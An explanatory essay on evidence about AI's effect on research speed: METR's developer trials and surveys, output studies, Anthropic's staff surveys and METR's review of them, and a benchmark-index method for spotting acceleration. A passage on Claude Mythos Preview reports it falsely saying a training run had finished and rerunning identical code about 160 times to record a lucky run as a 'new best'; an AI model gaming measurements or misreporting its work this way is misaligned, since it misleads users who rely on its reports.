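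Nobody made the developers use AI, and people who want to finish quickly will stop using a tool if they know it is slowing them down. So the developers either misjudged the tool or cared about something besides speed. Some said that working with AI took less effort, though others noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. Less effort might also make the time seem shorter, but the trial didn't test this. Nate Rush, who helped run the trial, told Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the research does not fully explain the gap between the developers' estimates and their actual speed.

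Developers may have misjudged AI's effect on their speed partly because they had no reliable way to work it out from their own tasks. Each developer finished about eight tasks with AI and seven without. The width of the trial's confidence interval implies that, even among tasks with the same forecast time, actual times often differed from the typical time by a factor of nearly two. With so few tasks, a developer whom AI slowed by 19% could have kept perfect records and still found anything from a 36% time saving to tasks taking more than twice as long.

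Random error can't explain why the developers were so far off on average, because it would have made some too optimistic and others too pessimistic. They had expected to save 24% of their time and afterwards reported saving 20%, so they may have just repeated their expectations, slightly lowered.

The slowdown applies to an unusual kind of work. Most programmers don't have five years' experience with a project of a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues say that people starting new projects or working on unfamiliar code could well be faster with AI. The tasks were also shorter than usual, because METR asked participants to break up any task longer than two hours. People who relied heavily on AI may have declined to take part.

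Lack of practice may also have contributed to the slowdown, since only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. The only developer who reported more than 50 hours of experience with it seemed to be about 25% faster with AI. After publication, however, a second developer told the researchers that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. AI had slowed him down, and including his tasks reduced the speed-up among experienced users to roughly zero.

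### The trial that developers didn't want to join

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, whose work included smaller and newer projects. AI tools had changed by then, and many developers were using agents such as Claude Code, which can carry out a whole task while the user does something else.

METR (2026) published the results in February. With AI allowed, tasks took 18% less time for the returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and 4% less for the new ones (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, so neither result establishes a speed-up by itself. But the returning developers' result differs from the 2025 result by more than chance alone would usually produce, which suggests that something had changed. It could have been the tools, or partly which ten of the 16 developers came back.

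METR described the first result as "a speedup of -18%", which literally means a slowdown. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, reports that the update left the estimate for the original developers "essentially unchanged", apparently mistaking −18% for a second slowdown. Other people read too much into the figure, and the blog post *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) objects to their claims that METR had found an 18% productivity boost.

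METR considers the data only very weak evidence of how much AI speeds people up, mainly because of who took part and what they worked on. More developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks he thought would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

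Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide most of AI's effect on speed. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves no time, and one task that AI shortens from 20 hours to two. AI cuts her total time from 38 hours to 20. If she withholds the long task, the trial will show no saving.

Lower pay probably made this worse. METR had cut the rate from $150 an hour to $50, so participants were paid less to work without AI. Some were also less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

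Agents made it hard to measure how long a task takes. If a developer starts an agent on one task and works on another for 40 minutes while it runs, it's unclear how many of those minutes belong to the first task. Counting them all hides the benefit of doing two things at once, while counting none ignores any attention she gave the agent.

METR believes that the missing people and tasks make its estimates too low and that developers in early 2026 were probably faster with AI than a year before. TFD (2026) tried to gauge how much faster in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. Across all developers, the estimated time saving was 6%. It was 12% on tasks where the developer had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the rest, so developers' forecasts may have been somewhat informative. The developer whom AI helped most saved an estimated 25%.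 If half the data were missing and resembled the most favourable cases in the sample, the overall saving would be about 20%. TFD calls this a rough exercise, and it can't account for tasks unlike any that developers submitted, such as the one that AI could shorten from 20 hours to two.

### Speed and value

Because fewer people were willing to work without AI, METR also tried asking more careful survey questions. Between February and April 2026, it surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent said AI made their work three times as fast. But when METR asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

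Both answers can be true. Suppose an engineer spends half of an eight-hour day writing code and the other half on meetings, reviews and deciding what to build. AI makes her coding three times as fast and does nothing for the rest. The work she used to do in a day now takes

$$\frac{4}{3} + 4 = 5\tfrac{1}{3} \text{ hours},$$

so she is $8 / 5\tfrac{1}{3} = 1.5$ times as fast overall. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, she would still need four hours for everything else and could not do better than twice as fast.

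She may instead keep coding for four hours and write three times as much. That day's work would take $12 + 4 = 16$ hours without AI, so she could truthfully report that AI had doubled her speed. But tripling her code does not triple its value if her other work stays the same. If the value of her day is the square root of the product of her code and her other work, it rises by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.7. The same threefold speed-up at coding can therefore mean an overall speed-up of 1.5, 1.7 or 2 times, depending on the question.

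METR (2026) explains that this order holds whenever people divide their time to get the most value and know how much AI helps with each task. The gain in value then lies between the speed-up on the old mix of tasks and the speed-up on the new mix. The 2025 trial gives reason to doubt that people know how much AI helps, and METR acknowledges that the order could reverse if they don't.

AI can speed up work far more than it adds value when people use it for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with, which METR calls "Cadillac tasks". For example, a researcher might have AI build an interactive display of her data that would have taken days by hand but hardly matters to the project. In January 2026, seven METR employees saved their sessions with Claude Code, and a language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work. METR (2026) found time savings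 of 1.5 to 13 times but regards them as a rough upper limit on the real gain. One employee reviewed eight pieces of work, and those he would not have done without AI made up about 47% of the estimated time.

Employees gave lower estimates of their own time savings than the language model did. Self-reports are therefore not always the most inflated measure, although these employees worked at the organisation that had made the problem of inflated self-reports widely known.

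METR's staff also reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have led them to lower their answers, either towards the truth or too far. They may also do different work from other respondents, or have less freedom to switch to tasks where AI helps most. METR leans weakly towards the view that knowing about the trial made its staff's answers more accurate. If so, people who know that they tend to overestimate can partly correct for it. But if knowing about the trial lowered the answers at all, then the answers depend on what respondents have read as well as on what AI does for them.

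The survey has other weaknesses. Only about 2% of the people METR cold-emailed responded, and those who did may have had unusually strong views about AI. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. It thought one of the others probably had agents doing an impressive amount of work, but doubted that the value had grown as much.

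The median respondent also recalled a 1.3-fold gain in value in March 2025, while the first trial was under way. Developers in that trial felt 1.25 times as fast with AI but were actually 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey's respondents overestimated their speed by the same factor, their reported threefold gain would really be twofold. Nobody knows whether this factor has stayed the same, but it would have to double to about 3 to cancel out the whole reported gain.

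METR suggests that AI companies, which also survey their own staff, should ask about value and put the questions to managers or productivity researchers.

### Counting what developers produce

Records of finished work don't rely on memory or guesswork. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, and colleagues usually review it before merging it.

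The company reached that level in ten months. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To separate the effect of AI from other changes, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose use of AI had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46, but this is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two other methods, which compared each developer only with people who had not yet started, gave average gains of roughly 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant by the usual standard.

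Two findings help reconcile the results with METR's 2025 trial. Developers' output rose only about 12% when they began using AI and kept rising as they used it more, whereas most of METR's participants were new to Cursor. The gain was also much larger in code projects begun since 2022 (44%) than in older ones (12%, not statistically significant), and METR had studied old projects.

Pull requests did not get smaller, so developers weren't reaching the target by splitting up their work. But each reviewer had to handle twice as many, and automated review took over much of the checking. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The target measured the extra code but did not measure this loss of human attention. The share of changes the company had to undo did not rise, which is some reassurance,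 although that measure misses faults that take longer to appear.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who started using AI with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Developers who used the full range of tools, from autocomplete to independent agents, made 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes). But they worked on only 50% more projects and issued only 30% more releases (packaged versions that people can install).

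Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the human work that remains between writing code and releasing it. In their model, extra code is a poor substitute for that work, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. As an illustration, let $X$ be the amount of code and $H$ the human work of reviewing and releasing it, both starting at 1 and given equal weight. Output is then

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

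If AI triples the amount of code and human work stays the same, output rises by 24%. With unlimited code, output would rise by only 26%, so writing code faster still would make almost no difference until people could also review code faster or let AI take over the later stages.

The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in three of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The study leaves out most software that companies write for their own use. Developers may also have adopted AI just as they were getting busier, though the researchers found no sign of this in the weeks before adoption.

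A Harvard study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton found a similar pattern inside companies. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports that the study covered more than 700 firms up to March 2026. After introducing AI agents, the firms produced 30% more lines of code, with no statistically significant change in how quickly they finished planned tasks and features. According to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, the average review time rose from 7.0 to 10.5 days. Commits rose by only 20%, compared with 180% in the GitHub study, probably in part because Chen and Stratton averaged over whole companies, including people who hardly used the tools.

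### What the 19% still tells us

Researchers, including He and colleagues and Demirer and colleagues, still cited the 19% slowdown in 2026. It was a sound measurement of the effect of early-2025 tools on mature projects. But it is no longer a good estimate of how AI affects developers' speed, even for the kind of developers METR studied, and the second trial was too compromised to provide a new estimate. The output studies make it likely that many developers now produce more with AI, though how much more depends heavily on what is counted.

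The trial is still good evidence that people can use a tool for months and be wrong about whether it saves them time. As of May 2026, METR knew of no other study that had compared people's estimates with measurements of the same quantity for the same people. The estimate of the error's size therefore comes from just 16 developers, too few to correct anyone else's estimate with confidence.

Developers' estimates of their own speed are unreliable for detecting a capability shift, because developers said AI made them faster both when it was slowing them down and later, when it was probably helping. Anyone relying on these estimates in early 2025 would have raised a false alarm. Developers' refusal to work without AI seems like stronger evidence, since they gave up paid work, but most participants in the first trial also kept using a tool that had slowed them down. METR is considering shorter,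 better-paid experiments, and experiments with fixed tasks so that developers can't hold back the work on which AI helps most. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, but even more of them might then refuse to take part.

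## Anthropic's staff surveys on whether a model could replace a researcher

In METR's trials, it mattered little whether developers judged their own speed correctly, but Anthropic has used its staff's answers to similar questions to help decide whether a new model needed stronger safeguards. It began doing this in November 2025, when its models became too good at the tests it had previously used to make that decision.

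### Why Anthropic asked its staff

Anthropic manages catastrophic risks under a voluntary framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. One of its thresholds at the time was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. AI that could do this might speed up AI research until the company could no longer assess new risks in time. Once a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have to protect it against theft and explain in writing why the model was unlikely to do harm in pursuit of its own goals.

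A whole job is hard to test, so Anthropic tested pieces of it, such as making code run faster, training a small language model or writing a compiler. A model that can't do these things can't replace a junior researcher, so the tests could rule the capability out as long as models kept failing them. But a model that passes may still lack something else the job requires, such as keeping a project on course for several weeks.

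Claude Opus 4.5 passed most of these tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), its published report on the model's tests, capabilities and risks, gives a score of 0.604 on one set of research tasks. Only a score below 0.6 would have ruled the capability out. In another task, the model made a piece of code run 252 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a person would need about eight hours to achieve a 200-fold speedup.

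Anthropic therefore added a survey of 18 technical staff, most of them among the 30 heaviest internal users of Claude Code. Each spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research tasks and taking notes. Anthropic decided in advance to treat the survey as evidence that the model lacked the capability if fewer than half of them thought it could completely automate a junior researcher and their median estimate of its effect on productivity was below threefold. None of the 18 thought it could replace a junior researcher, although two called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats. Their median estimate was that it doubled their productivity.

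This rule was lenient, because eight of the 18 could have said yes without changing the result. Using the median also mattered, because the mean gain was 220%, or 3.2 times the output. A median is a reasonable choice when a few people give enormous estimates, and Anthropic did at least write its rule down. It also made the answer matter less by promising a written assessment of sabotage risk for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not it had crossed the threshold.

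### The answers about Claude Opus 4.6

By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had passed most of the automated tests, and Anthropic based its decision mainly on a new survey with 16 respondents. It asked them whether, with up to three months of modest improvements to the software around it, the model could take over the work of an entry-level researcher or engineer (Anthropic's "L4" grade). According to the passages quoted in Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, 11 said this was unlikely, three said it was likely and two said the model could already do it.

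Anthropic then contacted the five who had not said "unlikely". It reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. By its count, none of the 16 believed the model could become a replacement. Even so, it described the model as in a "gray zone" where the capability was difficult to rule out.

Anthropic had good reason to question some of the five, because their other answers were inconsistent with a "yes". Some had doubted that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help, or had said that it barely raised their own productivity. But someone who answered "no" might also have misread the question, for example if they reported an eightfold gain in output and still thought the model was far from a junior researcher's level. Because Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied that the model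 was more capable, the follow-up could lower the count of five but not raise it.

Estimates of the productivity gain ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%. The mean was lower than for Opus 4.5, a weaker model. This drop probably reflects the survey more than the models, because with 16 participants, one person lowering an estimate from 700% to 100% reduces the mean by 37.5 points. The estimates also included the effect of the harness. In the earlier survey, most participants said they would rather lose Opus 4.5 than Claude Code.

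The question about the next three months was also hard because respondents had to guess whether other improvements as large as the one from an experimental harness were coming. On the code-speeding task, Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with Anthropic's standard harness and a 427-fold speedup with the experimental one. The first is just below the speedup Anthropic equates with eight hours of human work, and the second is well above the one it equates with 40 hours.

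### METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), which covers all its models, concluded that Opus 4.6 was far from fully automating research and that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was "very low". Anthropic let METR examine the argument and gave it unpublished material, including the survey questions. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish it.

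METR's main objection to the questionnaire was that its lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Respondents who thought the chance was 40% had to choose the same answer as those who thought it was one in a thousand. If all 16 had believed the chance was 40%, Anthropic would still have reported 0 of 16.

A short calculation shows when 50% would be the right place to draw the line. Let $p$ be the chance that the model has the capability, $M$ the harm from treating it as safe when it does, and $F$ the cost of precautions that prove unnecessary. Precautions are worth taking when $pM > (1-p)F$, or

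$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}.$$

If missing the capability is as bad as taking needless precautions, precautions are justified once the chance that the model has the capability exceeds 50%. If missing it is nine times as bad, they are justified above 10%. Zvi makes the same point, arguing that a model with a 10% chance of being over the threshold should already count as over it.

METR also found wording that could have discouraged respondents from rating the model highly. Anthropic had titled the questionnaire "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and opened it by telling staff that it was one of the main inputs to the ASL 4 decision. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR called this framing a minor problem, along with the small sample and the selective follow-up. It had seen only summaries of the follow-up conversations but had no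 reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

METR was more worried about treating the answers as reliable. Its 2025 trial of software developers had left it sceptical that people can judge how AI affects their work, and it thought they would be even worse at judging how much more a model they had hardly used could do with better tools. It also objected that AI might greatly speed up research without replacing anyone completely, for example by writing all the code, running the experiments and analysing the results while people still chose what to study.

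A simpler error was Anthropic's statement that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five people it contacted had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". Even if so, 15 people had answered "under 50%" after the follow-up, and one had given no usable answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this in a revised report, and to add that the question had assumed only "modest" improvements to the software around the model.

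METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" assessment if it had relied on the original report alone. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because the public had been using the model for months without credible reports that it had automated any dangerous field of research. Much of this evidence appeared only after the release. By the time METR published its review on 8 May 2026, Anthropic's staff had been using a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, for ten weeks.

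The review was not fully independent either, since Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic didn't veto it or remove anything from the text, and METR wants future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive information.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had replaced its policy by April 2026, when it published the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview. Under the new policy, a model crosses the threshold if it can substitute for all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling the pace. Anthropic still asked 18 people whether Mythos Preview could do the entry-level job. One thought it already could, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to after three months of work on its harness.

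| Model | Respondents | Could it replace an entry-level researcher? | Reported productivity with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 18 | None said yes | Median 2×, mean 3.2× |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | 2 said already, 3 said likely within three months; 0 reported after follow-up | Median 2×, mean 2.5× |
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 18 | 1 said already, 4 gave a 50% chance within three months | Geometric mean about 4× |

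Anthropic suspected that the numbers for Mythos would also have fallen if it had talked to the respondents, but this time it didn't. The unrevised answers are arguably more useful to outsiders because nobody has adjusted them in one direction.

Before any follow-up, respondents were slightly less likely to call Mythos a replacement for a junior researcher than they had been with Opus 4.6, although Anthropic describes Mythos as a striking leap in capability. With so few respondents, the difference could easily be chance. Respondents may also have come to think a junior researcher's job demands more as they learned where the models failed. In either case, answers to the most important question did not reflect the large improvement between the two models.

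The productivity estimates did rise, to a geometric mean of about fourfold. The geometric mean tends to be close to the median when estimates are spread over a wide range. Under Anthropic's rule for Opus 4.5, the survey could not be used to rule the capability out if the median was threefold or more, so Mythos would probably have failed. Anthropic had warned in November that the rule was new and likely to change, and the threshold itself had since changed. But the disadvantage of revising a test for each model is that nobody can tell whether the old version would have given a different answer.

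Anthropic concluded that Mythos was below the threshold mainly because its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, judged that the model did not seem close to replacing research staff, especially senior ones. The officer based this judgement on talking to employees and watching how research went. Anthropic admits that it is hard to show others the basis for this judgement, and it is less confident in the conclusion than it was for any earlier model.

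To illustrate that basis, Anthropic published examples of Mythos's failures. In one session, Mythos wrote a tutorial on adapting code for a different kind of chip, and the user found four factual errors, some of them after twice asking the model to check its facts. It also told the user that a training run had finished, because it had mistaken the target for the progress so far. Another user asked whether Anthropic's own programming interface accepts two user messages in a row. Mythos gave two confident explanations that contradicted each other. It ran a test only when the user told it to, and found that the interface does accept them. In a third case, Mythos had finished making a program faster but then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating identical code to get a lucky measurement, and recorded one unusually fast run as a "new best".

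A junior researcher who regularly did these things would soon lose the job. But Anthropic found the examples by searching internal reports of problems, which would turn up bad mistakes even if they were rare. Anthropic also says the cases represent wider patterns that several full-time employees had spent months trying to fix. That claim is more informative than the examples, but neither the claim nor the examples show how often Mythos fails compared with a person doing the same work.

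Outside testers tried Mythos on unpublished machine-learning research, and it rediscovered four of the five key ideas, compared with two for Opus 4.6. They estimated that the work would take an experienced engineer several days to a week. They limited the time Mythos could spend on experiments, so it might have done better with more. However, the task was well defined and gave quick feedback, which much research does not. Mythos was also still poor at judging its own ideas and drew overconfident conclusions.

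### Four times as productive

The fourfold figure alarmed people outside Anthropic more than the answers about replacing researchers did. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research wrote that it would expect powerful AI much sooner if the figure were literally true. That would mean AI increased Anthropic's output as much as having every technical employee work four times as fast without AI, in meetings as well as in coding. Redwood thought this very unlikely. It guessed, with low confidence, that the real factor was 1.55, and it believed that Anthropic employees who had thought carefully about the subject had estimates closer to 1.5 than to 4.

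Staff could have meant something weaker, such as that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. That work would include tasks nobody would have bothered to do by hand, so people can report larger gains in speed than in value, as they did in METR's survey of technical workers. If Anthropic's staff were reporting speed, their answers are compatible with Redwood's guess about value. But Anthropic didn't publish the wording of the question or how long people spent on it.

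Redwood and Anthropic also disagreed about what a fourfold gain would do to AI progress. Research requires computing power for experiments as well as people, and part of the progress in AI comes from bigger training runs instead of better ideas. Redwood supposes that better ideas account for about two-thirds of progress. If staff work $L$ times as fast and computing power follows its usual path, the pace of progress is then multiplied by roughly

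$$\tfrac{2}{3}L^{0.55} + \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

The exponent is below one because faster researchers would have to wait for computers. An $L$ of 4 would make progress about 1.75 times as fast, which is close to the doubling in Anthropic's threshold. Reaching that doubling would take an $L$ of 5.3. With Redwood's own guess of 1.55 for $L$, progress would be about 18% faster.

Anthropic estimated instead that doubling the pace would take roughly a fortyfold productivity gain, about ten times what it saw, but it did not publish the calculation. In Redwood's formula, that would require an exponent of about 0.25. Redwood considers values between 0.3 and 0.7 plausible, and at 0.3 a doubling would take a 21-fold gain. Anthropic's figure is not absurd if computing power limits research very severely, but it is outside the range Redwood finds reasonable. The figure would also make sense if Anthropic privately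 thought its staff were exaggerating, since a reported fortyfold gain might then mean a much smaller real one. Redwood asked the company which it meant.

### Later models in 2026

In its *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, Anthropic judged that the model did not advance the frontier beyond its most capable existing one. Anthropic had already decided that its strongest model couldn't replace researchers, so it didn't need to settle the question again for a weaker one.

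A report carried by the broker Webull says that by August Anthropic believed AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, and that it was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests were saturating. Anthropic now rated the risk from automated research as "low", up from "very low" in February. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company also did not plan to release an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos.

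This makes it harder to repeat METR's check on Opus 4.6 for a model that the public doesn't have, since that check drew on months of public use. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps govern the company, had the power to request an external review of the August report but, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, had not done so.

### What insiders are in a position to judge

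Employees know things that no outside tester can learn in a few days. Anthropic's staff had Mythos for six weeks before the company announced it. They use the models on real projects, know what a junior colleague does all day and can often tell when an answer is wrong. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, they should be good at saying which kinds of work a model still fails at. Their complaints about Opus 4.6 and Mythos were fairly specific and consistent. They said the models had poor taste, didn't understand the organisation's priorities and couldn't manage a week of ambiguous work.

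Staff have much less evidence for answering other questions. They are no better placed than the developers in METR's trials to judge their own productivity. They also don't get timely feedback on what a model could do after three months of improvements to its tools, because a newer model usually arrives first.

In the first weeks with Mythos, several Anthropic employees claimed that it had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic looked into each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a human's plan. Anthropic acknowledges that it checked only the positive claims, so it would not have found contributions that staff had underrated.

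Staff have conflicting incentives. Saying that a model can replace a researcher could lead to costly safeguards or delay a product, and the respondent's colleagues would know which answer the company hoped for. The AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in Zvi's first post on Opus 4.6, saw a clear potential for groupthink and for professional and social pressure. On the other hand, people who build a tool may be proud of it and exaggerate how much it helps them, and some employees joined Anthropic because they were worried about AI. In the same survey, staff could therefore understate the model's ability to replace a researcher and overstate how productive it makes them.

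### A better survey

Some improvements would take almost no effort. METR recommends using neutral wording, reporting how long each respondent had used the model, and letting people give any percentage, or at least adding an answer such as "under 1%". Anthropic could also follow up with all respondents, or a random sample of them, and publish their answers from before and after the follow-up. It could state in advance which results would lead to which precautions, as it did for Opus 4.5, but then apply the same rule to the next model too.

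METR wants to survey more employees, while Redwood would prefer to survey a few who understand exactly what each measure of productivity means. A larger sample would steady an average that one person can now move by dozens of points, but it would not remove errors that everyone shares, and colleagues who use the same model and discuss it with each other are likely to share many. For estimating productivity, a smaller group of well-briefed people seems the better choice, preferably with an outside organisation asking the questions, as Redwood suggests, so that the answers are comparable between companies and managers cannot see who said what.

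None of this would show how well the respondents judge models. To test that, Anthropic could ask 18 staff members to each list ten real assignments for a junior researcher and estimate the probability that the model would complete each one without help. It would then run the model on all 180 assignments and have reviewers grade the results without seeing the predictions. If the model completed half of the assignments to which staff had given a 20% chance, readers of the survey would know how far and in which direction to adjust the staff's other answers.

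## Finding a change of pace in a combined benchmark index

Anthropic also judged Claude Mythos Preview without relying on anyone's opinion, by putting its models' scores on hundreds of benchmarks onto one scale and checking whether the models had begun to improve faster. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which funded the work. Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

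Most benchmarks saturate too soon to show a change of pace on their own, and new ones are often too hard at first to distinguish between models, so researchers have to combine many of them into one index.

### One scale from many tests

Ho and colleagues assume that the score of a model $m$ on a benchmark $b$ follows

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big).$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The slope is high if the questions are similarly hard, because a model that can answer one can answer most of them. It is low if the benchmark mixes easy and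 hard questions.

This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models link them. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 for two tests, and an old model scores 50% on the easier one, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. A later model scores 88% on the same test, so its capability is two units higher, because $\sigma(2) = 0.88$. It scores only 12% on the harder test, so that test's difficulty is two units above the later model's capability. If a new model then scores 50% on the harder test, it is four units above the old model, although they have no test in common.

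Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which left about four-fifths of the possible combinations empty. They dropped models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, then found the capabilities, difficulties and slopes whose predictions came closest to the scores overall. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would not change the predictions, so the scale needs a fixed point. It also needs a fixed unit. They set both by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The ECI sets its scale from the scores of two models instead, and one unit on the paper's scale equals about 24 ECI points.

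The formula contains no dates, so steady progress is not built into it. Even so, the models that set records from 2023 onwards lie close to a straight line that rises by 0.55 units, or about 13 points, a year. Refitting the formula 100 times on random selections of benchmarks gave a median of 0.54 units a year, with 95% of the results between 0.43 and 0.64. The researchers also checked whether developers had tuned their models to the tests whose results they publish. Models scored 0.12 units higher on those tests than on others, a difference that equals less than three months of progress and was not statistically significant.

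One number cannot describe everything a model does. Claude models do better than the formula predicts at repairing software and worse on a test that uses images, so adding more coding tests to the index would raise Anthropic's scores. Splitting a benchmark in two would double its weight.

The index also needs a steady supply of tests near the level of the best models. An improvement of one unit raises a model's score from 50% to 73% on a test that matches its ability, but only from 98.2% to 99.3% on a test four units too easy, and noise can hide a difference that small. Epoch AI began tracking nine more benchmarks in June 2026 and another 13 in early July, seven of which feed the index. Each addition requires refitting the whole index, and the website Globaia warns that this can move earlier scores by a few points.

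### Fitting a bend

To look for a change of pace, Ho and colleagues fit two straight lines that meet at a date $\tau$:

$$C(t) = \begin{cases} a + s_1 t & \text{if } t \le \tau \\ a + s_1 \tau + s_2 (t - \tau) & \text{if } t > \tau. \end{cases}$$

The pace is $s_1$ before a date $\tau$, called the trend break, and $s_2$ after it. The fit estimates $\tau$ along with the two slopes. The slope ratio, $s_2/s_1$, is 2 if the pace has doubled. The method detects an acceleration when this ratio exceeds a set threshold.

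The researchers tested this on artificial histories, typically with 600 models over ten years and 30 benchmarks. Each model took a random quarter of the benchmarks. The researchers changed the pace on a known date and gave the method only the scores. With moderate noise and all models speeding up, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Noise mattered most, and raising it from half the moderate level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

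The size of the acceleration hardly affected how long it took to detect. This surprised the researchers because, in the theory of change detection, a large change is much quicker to confirm than a small one. Most of the delay may have been spent waiting for new models, which takes just as long whether the pace has doubled or risen eightfold.

Detection would probably take longer on the real index. Only ten models raised the record in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, about one every three months. A doubled pace adds only about 3 points in three months, which is less than the distance from o3-pro's score to the top of its 90% interval.

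In simulated histories with no acceleration, the method still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. The fit puts the bend wherever it reduces the errors most, so it will often find a date at which random scatter looks like a change. If that date is close to the end of the data, the second line is fitted to only a few models and its slope can be almost anything.

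### How often an alarm would be right

With a false-alarm rate of 38%, the share of alarms that are right can be well below 62%, because it also depends on how common real accelerations are. Suppose an analyst watches 1,000 periods as long as the simulated ones, 100 of them contain a real acceleration, and the method detects 90 of those. In the other 900 periods, it raises 342 false alarms. Only 90 of the 432 alarms, or 21%, are right.

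The 90% share of accelerations found and the 10% share of periods with a real acceleration are assumptions. The paper reports how quickly the method finds accelerations but gives neither figure. The table keeps the 90% fixed and varies the other two numbers.

| Periods with a real acceleration | Alarms that are right, at 14% false alarms | At 38% | At 54% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 42% | 21% | 16% |
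| 30% | 73% | 50% | 42% |
| 50% | 87% | 70% | 63% |

An alarm should therefore not persuade anyone who thought an acceleration unlikely, but someone who already had good reason to expect one could take the alarm fairly seriously. The absence of an alarm is more informative. In the example, only ten of the 568 periods without an alarm contain an acceleration, so the chance of an acceleration falls from 10% to under 2% when there is no alarm.

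An alarm multiplies the odds of a real acceleration by 0.9/0.38, or about 2.4. A second alarm from an instrument with the same error rates, but independent errors, would raise the chance of a real acceleration from 21% to 38%. But instruments for measuring AI are rarely independent, since they test the same models, often on the same kinds of task.

Ho and colleagues call their method ad hoc and recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate. They suggest that proper sequential tests, which include CUSUM, could raise fewer false alarms. If 10% of periods contain an acceleration, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 10% for half of the alarms to be correct.

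### The break in April 2024

When the researchers applied the method to real models, they found a break in April 2024. The pace rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a slope ratio of 1.95. Their alarm threshold was 2, so by their own rule they had not detected an acceleration. When the threshold equals the change one hopes to find, estimates of a true doubling fall below it about half the time, however much data there is.

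If the simulated lag had applied, analysts would have known about the change by July 2024. In its first paper on time horizons, published in March 2025, 11 months after the break, METR suggested that progress might have sped up during 2024. Ho and colleagues published their paper around the start of December 2025, 20 months after the break.

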